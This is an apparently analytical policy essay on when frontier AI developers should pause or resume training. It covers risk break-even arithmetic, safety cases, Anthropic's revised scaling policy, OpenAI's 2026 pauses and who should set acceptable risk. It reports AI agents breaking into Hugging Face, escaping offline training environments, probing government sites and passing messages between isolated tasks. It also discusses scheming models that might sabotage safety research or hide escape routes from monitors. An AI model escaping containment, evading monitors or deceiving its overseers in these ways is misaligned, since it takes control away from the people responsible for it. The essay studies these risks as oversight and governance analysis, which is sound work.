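Suppose that resuming now carries a 2% risk of catastrophe. Three months of safety work would cut the leader's risk to 1%, but with probability *q* a rival gets there first, at a risk of 10%. Assume that only the risk of whoever gets there first matters. The total risk after pausing is then

(1 − *q*) × 1% + *q* × 10% = 1% + 9*q* percentage points.

Pausing helps only if this is below 2%, so *q* must be below 1 in 9, or about 11%. A developer with a year's lead could easily meet that condition, but one with a month's lead probably couldn't.

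The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Risk if the leader resumes now | Risk after pausing | Pausing helps if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2% | 1% + 9*q* points | 11% |
| The pause persuades the rival to cut its risk to 4% | 2% | 1% + 3*q* points | 33% |
| The leader's own risk is three times its estimate | 6% | 3% + 7*q* points | 43% |
| Both companies' risks are three times the estimates | 6% | 3% + 27*q* points | 11% |
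| Safety work cuts the leader's risk only to 1.5% | 2% | 1.5% + 8.5*q* points | 6% |

If the leader underestimates everyone's risk by the same factor, the break-even point doesn't move. The dangerous mistake is for the leader to underestimate only its own risk. With *q* at 30%, a leader that believes the original figures will resume, because it thinks pausing would raise the risk from 2% to 3.7%. If its own risk is really three times as high, pausing would have lowered the total risk from 6% to 5.1%.

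Two developers can make this mistake about each other. Suppose each thinks its own risk is 2% and the other's is 10%, when both are really 6%, and each puts *q* at 30%. Both resume, and the risk is 6%. If both had paused and halved their risk, it would have been 3%.

A pause can also change *q*. At a *q* of 20%, pausing raises the total to 2.8%. If there is an even chance that the rival pauses for as long in response, and so can't overtake, *q* falls to 10% and the total to 1.9%. But the rival might instead speed up to take advantage of the pause, which would raise *q*.

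The most doubtful assumption is that only the first model to be built poses a risk. If the rival builds its model anyway and its 10% risk comes on top of the leader's, the total is 11.8% if the leader resumes now and 10.9% if it pauses first. Pausing is then better whatever *q* is. Resuming now would be better only if it cut the rival's risk from 10% to below about 9.1%, for example because the leader's model found and fixed software flaws that the rival's model could exploit. That reduction is modest, so the relative argument may still hold, but a developer that relies on it should explain how its lead would make its rivals' models less dangerous.

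Even when the relative test favours a pause, it tends to favour a short one. After the first three months, the leader's risk is 1%. If another three months would halve it again, a second pause helps only if the chance of being overtaken during it is below about 5%. For a third pause, the threshold is below 3%. Each pause removes less risk than the last while the leader's advantage shrinks, so the leader will usually resume long before its risk falls close to 1 in 100,000.

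### Probably safe and demonstrably safe

Ryan Greenblatt's other objection to safety cases is that companies are unlikely to produce strong ones in time. He considered "high-assurance" cases, which might have to show that a company's total existential risk over its lifetime is below about 0.25%. He thought companies had less than a 20% chance of making such a case for AI that outperforms top human experts if they built it within four years.

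He gave two main reasons. First, the developer would have to protect its model's weights from the best hackers of the most capable states, which would slow its work severely. The second reason was scheming. Even if the evidence turned out unusually favorable, which he thought about 15% likely, he would still put the probability of scheming at around 3%. The developer would then need another argument for a roughly thirteenfold reduction in risk. Safeguards designed to work against a scheming model might provide a tenfold reduction, but he thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that the company couldn't achieve this without an unacceptable burden.

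AI systems could speed up the safety research. Greenblatt optimistically estimated that they would add the equivalent of six years of work. About five of those years would come from systems that make research ten times faster, but the developer would first need good reason to think those systems weren't sabotaging the work.

None of this means the AI would probably be dangerous. Greenblatt distinguishes an 80% chance that a system is safe from high confidence that it is safe in 80% of the situations that could arise. If nobody can tell eight safe models from two dangerous ones, each of the ten has an 80% chance of being safe, but no developer can write a high-assurance case for any of them. A test that identified the eight safe models would let their developers write one. Writing an argument that outsiders can audit is also harder than collecting enough evidence to convince one expert who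 has studied the system for a long time.

Greenblatt doesn't expect any company to pause just because it can't make a high-assurance case, and he thinks the more responsible ones probably shouldn't pause. They could use their powerful but unproven systems to reduce the risk from others, and proving those systems safe could take years. He thinks companies would probably continue even if they believed they were imposing a 5% existential risk each year, though some might stop at more than 50%. He would therefore put more work into evidence of danger that outsiders can understand, because it could lead to action even where no safety case is possible.

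An informal survey of people working on AI safety cases found similar doubts about timing. Joshua Clymer thought that developers could already give high assurance against some kinds of misuse, but could not give it against extinction-level threats from vastly superhuman AI for at least five years. He thought it possible, though, to be more than 90% confident that such AI was safe, and perhaps more than 95% after a couple of years of careful research. Developers would use a system they trusted to check a slightly more capable one, then use that one to check the next, and so on. If each of ten steps were 99% reliable, the whole process would be about 90% reliable, which might count as probably safe but is far below the confidence a strict limit requires.

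The survey is weak evidence of what experts in general believe, because only Clymer and one anonymous expert answered by email and the other views came from published work. But Greenblatt and Clymer, who disagree about a good deal, both think the strongest cases would take years. If they are right, an absolute standard would in practice require a very long pause for the most capable systems, rather than the few weeks companies have tried so far.

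### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic once came close to the absolute view. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a "public commitment" not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep risks "below acceptable levels".

The commitment had an escape clause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research organisation GovAI, traces its history. The original policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from 2024, covered the much more ordinary case in which a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

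Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, dropped the commitment to pause alone. If one developer stopped while others went ahead without strong safeguards, Anthropic reasoned, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It admitted that this situation had not yet arisen. It now commits to delaying development in two situations:

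- It has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

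Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave his own reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). One was that the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgment. If staff declared that a model had crossed a high threshold, the company might have to stop for years, so there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it hadn't. Karnofsky had felt this pressure himself, though he did not think it had led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls.

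Another was what he calls the "grey zone", where a developer can't show that the risk is low but also can't convince others that it is high. In May 2025, Anthropic activated stronger protections against weapons misuse because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that stopped work in the grey zone might look alarmist, and its rivals might find it easier to raise money and recruit staff.

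Karnofsky also rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would prefer that everyone hold back but fears being the only one to do so. He thinks some companies near the frontier would treat another company's pause as an opportunity. In the break-even example, a pause would then raise *q*. He accepts that pausing alone could be right in some future circumstances, but doubts that anyone can specify them well enough in advance to make a binding commitment.

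These arguments show more convincingly that a rigid promise can backfire than that a pause would. The pressure to underestimate a model's abilities arose because one finding would trigger a drastic consequence. A company could reduce that pressure by letting outsiders make the finding, while keeping the consequence. Karnofsky's prediction about how rivals would react was also untested when he made it.

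Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. As they saw it, Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. They preferred the last, partly because the escape clause would have rewarded Anthropic for arguing that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They still thought that the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risk, and that other companies might copy the weaker promise without the new risk reports. They added that if the problem is collective, Anthropic's own reasoning requires it to push harder for regulation.

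Others saw a broken promise. One reader replied to Karnofsky that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast". Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving that impression. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objected that Anthropic would judge its own "strong argument" and that no step in the policy would block a release. Thezvi also noted that the list of commitments doesn't cover the case of a close competitor with weaker safeguards. Thezvi considers this the most likely case, and it is also where the two views differ most.

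Anthropic has since partly reversed course. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it was free to pause even when the policy didn't require it. The July version adds that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in situations the list leaves out. This covers the gap thezvi found, but only with a statement of intent.

Anthropic then used that freedom. On November 30, it announced that it had delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the delay is six weeks and that Dario Amodei said he could extend it if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory. Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on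 the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The rise is some evidence that investors didn't expect Anthropic to lose its position because of a six-week delay, though shares move for many reasons.

Amodei has not adopted the absolute view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he now wants companies to slow down, but he still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This condition is absolute but very weak, because a developer could believe that safe AI is possible without knowing whether its own next model is safe.

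The delay and OpenAI's 11-day pause in September both fit Greenblatt's expectation that companies would pause only briefly. The delay also weakens the claim that a leading developer can't withstand stopping alone. A company seems able to withstand a pause of a few weeks, but neither pause shows that it could survive one lasting years.

### Choosing a baseline

The relative view relies on marginal risk, which is a sensible measure for some kinds of misuse. If a new model only repeats abilities that anyone can already get easily elsewhere, withholding it prevents very little harm. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes this argument for models whose weights the public can download. Even for these models, a comparison on the day of release may miss what happens later, because users can retrain the model and remove its protections.

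The result depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose that the yearly risk of a catastrophic biological attack is 36 in a million once a new model is in use. The developer could report any of these increases:

| Baseline | Risk at the baseline, per million per year | Increase, per million per year |
|---|---|---|
| A world without AI | 10 | 26 |
| Rivals' current models | 30 | 6 |
| Rivals' current models and the developer's own | 34 | 2 |

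If the limit on the increase were 5 in a million, the model would pass only against the last baseline. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers use different baselines, including human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI marked down Google DeepMind because the company's framework allows a comparison with competitors to justify deployment.

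Koessler and colleagues would usually apply limits to marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, but not where it creates a new one, such as a model that escapes control. Murray and colleagues likewise note that loss of control has no baseline without AI. A developer that compares its risk of losing control with a rival's is therefore using a baseline that AI companies created.

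When each new model becomes part of the next baseline, total risk can climb without anyone breaking a rule. If each release adds 2 in a million to the yearly risk, every release stays under a limit of 5 in a million, but after 20 releases the yearly risk has risen by 40 in a million. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. Raman and colleagues warn of exponential growth and call using existing models as a baseline a "slippery slope".

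European transport regulators use a relative rule without this problem. Under GAMAB (from the French for "globally at least as good"), a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. A new railway, for example, is compared with a similar one whose risk people already accept, so the rule holds risk steady or lowers it. A rule that lets an AI developer match its least careful rival lets risk rise, because nobody has accepted the rival's level of risk.

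A fixed baseline would prevent this gradual rise. Anthropic already uses one in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which depends on whether a team with the model could do what would otherwise require a world-leading specialist. Anthropic's example of "otherwise" is a world with only the best models of 2023, a baseline that later models can't raise.

However, a fixed baseline can make one developer responsible for what others have done. If the limit is a total increase of 5 in a million and two companies have each added 2, a third company with an equally safe model must stay out of the market. Greenblatt suggested that, ideally, the whole industry would share one risk budget and companies would trade parts of it. This would at least make competition for the remaining budget explicit.

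### Two verdicts instead of one

A safety case can have a comparative objective, as in Buhl and colleagues' example of comparing a self-driving car with human drivers. But regulators can measure how often human drivers crash, and society has long tolerated that risk. A developer that wants to resume because of its rivals is comparing its model with one that may not exist yet and that nobody has judged acceptable.

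It also needs different evidence. Reviewers can attack a monitor or inspect a training cluster, but they can't test *q* that way. Karnofsky concedes that competitors' safeguards are very hard to know, as are even the abilities of their unreleased models. A reviewer with access to several companies, as METR had for its report on four of them, could estimate how close a rival is and share the estimate if the companies allowed it.

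The relative argument can be a good reason to resume, but calling it a safety case is misleading. In the original example, with *q* at 30%, resuming passes the relative test at a 2% risk of catastrophe. Most people who heard that a developer had a safety case for resuming would think the risk was much lower.

A developer could instead publish two verdicts. In the first, it would state that it can't show that the risk is below 1 in 100,000, and that its best estimate is 2%. In the second, it would state that it expects a pause to raise the total risk to 3.7%, because it sees a 30% chance that a less careful rival will overtake it. Readers could accept one verdict and dispute the other. If the rival then paused, the first verdict would still hold, but the second would no longer apply, and the developer would have to stop or find another reason to continue.

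When the organisation now called METR introduced the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, it proposed that a developer that kept scaling because of its rivals would have to tell its employees, board and government that its scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky, who worked on the proposal, would now soften that language because he thinks a developer will often be unable to prove that the danger is immediate. He also thinks companies will be more honest about risk if an unwelcome conclusion doesn't force them to stop.

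Anthropic's current policy partly separates the verdict on absolute risk from the verdict on marginal risk. The company promises to acknowledge significant absolute risk even when its own marginal contribution is small. If it thinks the industry-wide risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify proceeding, it must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal argument plays a major role, the report needs approval from both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

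However, Anthropic decides whether the industry-wide risk is high. If it judges the risk to be low, it needs no marginal analysis or special approval, so some of the pressure that Karnofsky described could return. Requiring both verdicts every time would remove the incentive to judge the risk low. It would also give governments something to act on, because a developer that calls its own model too risky, but expects rivals to build a worse one if it stops, has made an argument for restraining them as well.

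## Who sets the bar during a voluntary pause

Even a developer that publishes honest verdicts on its own risk chooses the standard, judges its own case and decides when to continue. OpenAI did all three in its two pauses of 2026, because no law had required it to stop and no outsider had to approve the restart.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

Right after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. Staff then reviewed the affected work item by item and decided what could safely restart. On August 18, the company announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run would stay on hold until the company had "more evidence of alignment".

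Under the announcement, work involving Astra could restart only after moving to systems that met new security requirements, such as network isolation that a single break-in could not defeat. An inspector with access could check whether the systems met those requirements. The condition for restarting the largest run was much vaguer, since OpenAI did not specify how much evidence of alignment would be enough or who would decide.

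According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic saw no need to follow OpenAI in pausing and said its guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require it. Anthropic's models had also broken into real systems during tests, so the two companies may have differed more in what they thought a pause was for than in how their models behaved.

The second pause followed a smaller incident. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that on September 20, an agent training on a search task reached a public chatbot. The task was meant to use an offline copy of the web, but the agent found a gap in the filter that controls which internet addresses a machine can look up. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* linked the pause to agents that had probed government websites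 in unexpected ways. OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

OpenAI already had a safety case for this work. According to the company's report, which IANS quotes, the case rested on two assumptions: that the model had no way onto the live internet, and that monitors would catch any attempt that got through. One incident disproved the first assumption, so the company had good reason to stop other runs too.

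Before ending the pause, OpenAI required staff to confirm that the gap was closed and to do more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The red-teaming requirement specified effort but not results, so testers could have met it by attacking for a week, even if they found ten new ways out. OpenAI could instead have required a fresh team to make 300 varied attempts without an escape. By the 3/*n* rule, that would have put the success rate of such attempts below about 1 in 100, at 95% confidence.

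During the pause, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic AI risk is acceptable, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*. Taken literally, this limit of zero would prevent any frontier run from ever resuming. OpenAI resumed about a week later. Altman may have meant that the industry should aim for zero, but a reviewer can't use an aim to decide whether a particular run is safe enough.

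The pause ended on October 1. On October 23, OpenAI said it had resumed training and internal use of its most advanced models, with tighter security and no internet access during training (KSL, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explained the new safeguards the same day. Outsiders therefore could not review that explanation until three weeks after the restart, too late for any flaw they found to affect it.

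The explanation is about containment. OpenAI built an offline environment with several layers of isolation and had its strongest models attack it at scale. The attacking agents escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between supposedly isolated tasks. These findings show that the search was serious, and OpenAI could fix the weaknesses it found, but finding so many also suggests that more remain. The attackers were also the same kind of model that the environment has to contain, and a scheming model might not reveal the best escape route it found.

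### The September guidelines

OpenAI published its guidelines for safety cases on September 28, three days before the pause ended. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure in detail:

1. Before starting or continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run, the training team writes a safety case. It covers alignment training, containment and monitoring.
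2. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report, which looks for holes in the case and gives an independent assessment of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. Once the run is under way, it pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, staff start a plan to pause every affected run.

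At OpenAI, the senior leader in charge of a run is directly responsible for its safety case, and the company counts this in performance reviews. Internal overseers, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, can read the case, and auditors are supposed to get enough access to check it. OpenAI promises to investigate the root cause of any serious incident and publish what it finds.

The dissenting report is better than asking a team to criticise its own work. Several people must be satisfied before a run goes ahead, but one person can stop it, which is sensible when wrongly continuing would be much worse than wrongly stopping. However, OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, and 卜 reports that it was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. The procedure 卜 describes also sets no numerical limit on risk.

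Without a stated limit, the strictest reviewer sets the bar. Suppose the three senior leaders would accept risks of up to 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Because each has a veto, the effective limit is 1 in 100,000. If the strictest one leaves and the successor would accept 1 in 1,000, the limit rises to 1 in 10,000 without any rule changing, and the other two may not notice.

Three vetoes also offer much less protection if the people who hold them think alike. Suppose each reviewer would spot a fatal flaw in a case half the time. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one spots it is 87.5%. If they rely on the same briefing and always reach the same verdict, it is 50%. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under a new vice-president in July 2026, when its head of safety left.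 The merger may have brought safety staff closer to important decisions, but it may also have made it harder for them to oppose the people running the research.

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, has raised similar doubts. He resigned and argued that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He blamed the culture more than any missing rule, saying the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

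OpenAI also dismissed three safety employees that autumn, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its work on safety cases. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to the press or dealing improperly with outside organisations. They write that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly, and that nobody could tell any longer what was allowed. The letter gives only one side of the dispute. But even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, its guidelines depend on someone being willing to write a harsh report about a run that senior colleagues want to continue. An employee who is unsure what might get them dismissed will probably write a milder one.

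### OpenAI's proposals for outsiders and rivals

Korbak and colleagues also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to drop its plans for outside auditors. On September 12, Altman had promised independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. The plans went ahead, and in mid-November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Its protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication.

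OpenAI still has a strong influence on what such assessors do. In September, it published four areas it wanted outsiders to assess and seven principles for them to follow (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle gives the company time to fix problems before the assessors publish them. That is normal practice for security flaws, which attackers could otherwise exploit. A delay is harder to justify when assessors find a safety case inadequate, because the public could be kept from learning this until after the run has resumed.

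On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company now handles a model from training to release. A model needs one review before staff can use it outside research and another before release. If someone orders a halt, a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds. Human review now takes much longer. In August, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff then had 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. A halt could therefore come an hour after the activity was first detected, and Knight Capital lost $460 million in less time than that.

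In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligent AI may become relative to people. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and as people became more capable.

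The proposed yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives probability *p*ᵢ to each word that actually comes next in a text of *N* words, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N) / *N*).

A model that gives each correct word a 1 in 8 chance has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. Developers can calculate it with little compute for almost any model, and it usually falls gradually during training, so they could tell when a model was approaching a limit.

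Perplexity doesn't measure danger. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it any better at predicting text, and both of OpenAI's pauses involved reinforcement learning. Perplexity also doesn't reflect how many copies of a model are running or which tools they have, both of which mattered a great deal in the Hugging Face attack. Developers would also have to measure perplexity on the same text and make sure nobody had trained on it.

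Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. To express that threshold as a perplexity, someone would have to find the point where monitoring stops working, which may differ between models. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. It also doesn't define what would count as enough safeguards.

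### What the law settles

Most current laws on frontier AI make each company state its own level of safety and then hold the company to it. The FAA, by contrast, sets a level of safety for aircraft that everyone must meet.

Developers who sign the EU's *Code of Practice* promise to define criteria for the systemic risks they will accept. The criteria must include measurable tiers, which can be based on a model's capabilities, and the developer must leave a margin for error. If the risks don't meet these criteria, the developer may not go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model. Each developer writes its own criteria, though the European Commission can challenge them.

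On paper, the Code therefore covers training and internal use. The EU's AI Act, the law behind the Code, is less clear because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and restrict a model's sale in Europe. But a developer could argue that the exemption covers a paused training run for an unreleased model.

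California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that describes the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk and how they decide whether their safeguards are adequate. The law explicitly covers internal use. Developers must explain how they manage the risk that a model evades oversight inside the company, and they must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments. The law covers training less directly, through whatever developers commit to in their frameworks. No official has to approve a training run before it starts or resumes.

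The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. This would have set the same limit for every large developer, although the limit wasn't numerical and covered only deployment. The amendment that aligned the law with California's replaced the ban with a duty to publish and follow a framework. The amended law covers internal use in much the same way as California's, but it doesn't take effect until January 2027, so it didn't apply during the 2026 pauses.

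Illinois has added a check on whether developers keep their promises. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), it is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor could catch a developer that promised a dissenting report and never commissioned one. But if the framework has no rule for restarting a paused run, the auditor has little to check the restart against. How much the audits cover training and internal use will probably depend on how much each developer has written about those activities.

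Laws of this kind can punish a developer for promising too much. In September, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported a complaint by the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, alleging that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so. If the watchdog is right, OpenAI may have broken the law by failing to keep its own commitment. A developer with a vaguer framework might have published just as little without breaking the law.

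Such laws still let staff and journalists compare a company's conduct with its promises, and a company that weakens a promise has to do so in public. But a developer can limit what it puts into the document that the law covers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European rules, applies to models it has released and only "in some cases" to internal use, where the risk is that a model will get around oversight. The broader rules are in its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) describes as including internal practices that go beyond the legal requirements. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was planning to rewrite those rules in August, when its largest run was on hold. The company could therefore have changed the requirements for its own run while that run was paused.

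### The candidates

Seven kinds of people or bodies could plausibly set the bar:

| Candidate | Authority | Knowledge | Conflicts of interest | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | Can stop or restart any run | Know the model and safeguards best | Gain from resuming | Hours or days |
| A board or trust | Can overrule managers if the company's rules allow it | Rely on what managers show them | Directors have duties to the company; trustees may be more independent | Days or weeks |
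| Outside reviewers | Only what the developer grants | Strong on the questions they study | Depend on developers for access and goodwill | Weeks or months |
| A group of developers | Only over members who agree | Understand the technology well | Share an interest in a bar they can all meet | Months |
| A government institute | Usually advisory | Can combine technical skill with secret intelligence | May share its government's wish for a strong AI industry | Weeks |
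| A regulator | Can bind every company if the law allows it | Often less than the developer has | Faces lobbying, and staff may hope for jobs in the industry | Months, or days if it prepares |
| The public, through consultation | No direct power, but the best claim to decide what risks people should bear | Know what they value, but little about how models fail | Bear the risk and share the benefits | Months or years |

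Company leaders know the most but also have the worst conflict of interest, which is partly why boards exist. Since 2024, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has had the power to delay model releases. The committee can be asked to decide on a release by a set date, but a training run can become dangerous on any day. The committee would need a similar power to delay restarts after a pause, and would need to see the dissenting report before managers had resolved every disagreement in it.

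Anthropic has tried to make oversight more independent of its managers. It set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust with members who had no financial stake in the company, and gave them the power to elect some of the company's directors. Under Anthropic's current policy, the trust can request an external review of a risk report and approves the reviewers. This addresses one of the main complaints about external reviews, that the company under review picks its own reviewers.

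Choosing the reviewers isn't enough if the company controls what they can see or publish. Anthropic had both kinds of control over METR's reviews this autumn. A trust that wanted an independent check would have to settle access and redactions as well as who the reviewers are. It would also have to ask for the review early enough for it to be finished before the company makes its decision.

If developers set the bar as a group, they could keep the careful ones from falling behind, which is why OpenAI wants to build industry standards "with or without government support". The members would have the technical knowledge to write a good standard, but each would be tempted to argue for a threshold just above its own next model, and the established companies might agree on a test that newcomers can't afford. Agreements among competitors to hold back products can also conflict with competition law,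 so even a well-meaning group might need a government's permission.

Governments could do more of the judging. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions that test models before deployment and support independent assessments. Such tests would have come too late for the July and September incidents, which both happened inside the company. A public institution could help during a pause only if it had access to models in training.

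A regulator has the most useful power, which is to withhold consent for a restart. Under a standard condition of British nuclear site licences, for example, the regulator can require an operator to get its consent before restarting a reactor after a planned shutdown for inspection. The operator prepares the safety case but can't approve it. The regulator can often respond quickly because its inspectors already know the plant. No frontier AI regulator has comparable power or inspectors, and building both would take years. A regulator with the power but not the inspectors would either cause long delays or approve restarts on the developer's word.

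### Whether society should set the level

Developers often say that the public should decide. Google DeepMind wrote that society should determine which harms are severe. Constantin reports that Altman and Brockman leave society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

There is a good argument for having someone other than the developer set the bar. A training run imposes risk on people who have no say in it, and technical knowledge can't show how much risk they ought to accept. The developer also has the wrong incentives. Suppose that restarting a run a month early would earn it $1 billion, and that a catastrophe would cost the world $10 trillion. The developer can't lose more than it is worth, say $1 trillion, so it would break even at a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe. If the rest of the world gained nothing from the early restart, the highest risk worth accepting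 for everyone together would be 1 in 10,000.

A company that considers only its own profit can also be too cautious. If the early month were worth another $19 billion to the public, the total benefit would be $20 billion, and the break-even risk for everyone would be 1 in 500. In both cases, the company would be weighing the wrong gains and losses. A public body might reject this kind of calculation altogether, because the people who gain from the model may not be the people who would die.

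California's law already specifies how much harm counts as catastrophic, but no public body has set an acceptable probability of that harm. The practical argument for letting a developer choose that probability is that, with a run halted, it has to decide something. The developer may think the law's harm figures are too low for its own purposes, but it can no longer say that society has left severe harm undefined.

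The developer can also delay the decision by staying paused. Delay would hurt the developer and the people who would have benefited from its work, and it might make everyone less safe if a less careful rival overtakes it. These harms may be good reasons to resume, but they don't give the developer any special right to choose how much risk other people bear.

A public decision could take a long time, though. Britain's limits on nuclear risk owe a good deal to a public inquiry into a proposed reactor, Sizewell B, which held hearings from 1983 to 1985. The inspector's 1987 report recommended that the Health and Safety Executive publish its view of what risks were tolerable. The Executive did so in 1988 and revised the document in 1992, after public comment. That process gave the limits a legitimacy that no company's figure could have, but it took most of a decade, and a frontier developer may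 train several generations of models in that time.

A developer could set a provisional limit on acceptable risk and still accept that the choice belongs to the public. It would have to publish the limit before halting a run, because afterwards it could choose one its safety case already meets. It could also commission a consultation that asked ordinary people concrete questions, such as how large a risk of 10,000 deaths they would accept for a treatment arriving a year sooner. Answers often change with the wording, so the results couldn't fix a precise number. They might still show whether most people's tolerance is closer to 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, which developers currently don't know. The limit should expire after a year or so, and any limit set by a public body should replace it.

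Such a level would bind nobody else, and a company could drop it under pressure. It would still be better than the current arrangement, in which a reviewer with a veto applies a standard that neither the public nor the training team can see.

### Setting, judging and halting

Much of the disagreement about who should be in charge comes from treating three powers as one: setting the standard, judging whether a case meets it, and ordering a halt. Setting the standard is a choice about values that can be made slowly and in advance. Judging a case takes technical skill, access and independence. Whoever orders a halt must act quickly, and may have very little evidence.

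OpenAI held all three powers in September. The advantage was that staff could stop the affected run without asking anyone. The disadvantages came later in the process, because people who judge a case and also control the standard can lower the standard when the case falls short. They may also be reluctant to give a bad verdict when they know it will stop their own company's work, which is the pressure Karnofsky described at Anthropic.

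The power to halt is the easiest to share. The on-call engineer, whoever wrote the dissenting report, an embedded assessor and a regulator could all have it, since a mistaken halt usually causes only a delay. These delays can still add up. If ten parties each ordered one mistaken halt a year, and each halt lasted two days, a developer would lose 20 days a year. One solution is for a halt to expire after a few days unless the people responsible for judging the case confirm it. They would need to be able to extend it while they investigated, or a developer could just wait for the halt to expire.

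Restarting a run should be harder than halting it, and the choice of who judges the safety case matters most at the restart. A developer could promise now that a run halted for safety reasons will stay halted until a named outside team has reported on the revised case. OpenAI's embedded assessors could be that team if they had studied the training cluster in advance. The developer would give up some control over its schedule, and the assessors would have to accept responsibility for a decision that could cause large losses either way. They might be reluctant without legal protection, since a company could sue them for a refusal and victims could sue them for an approval.

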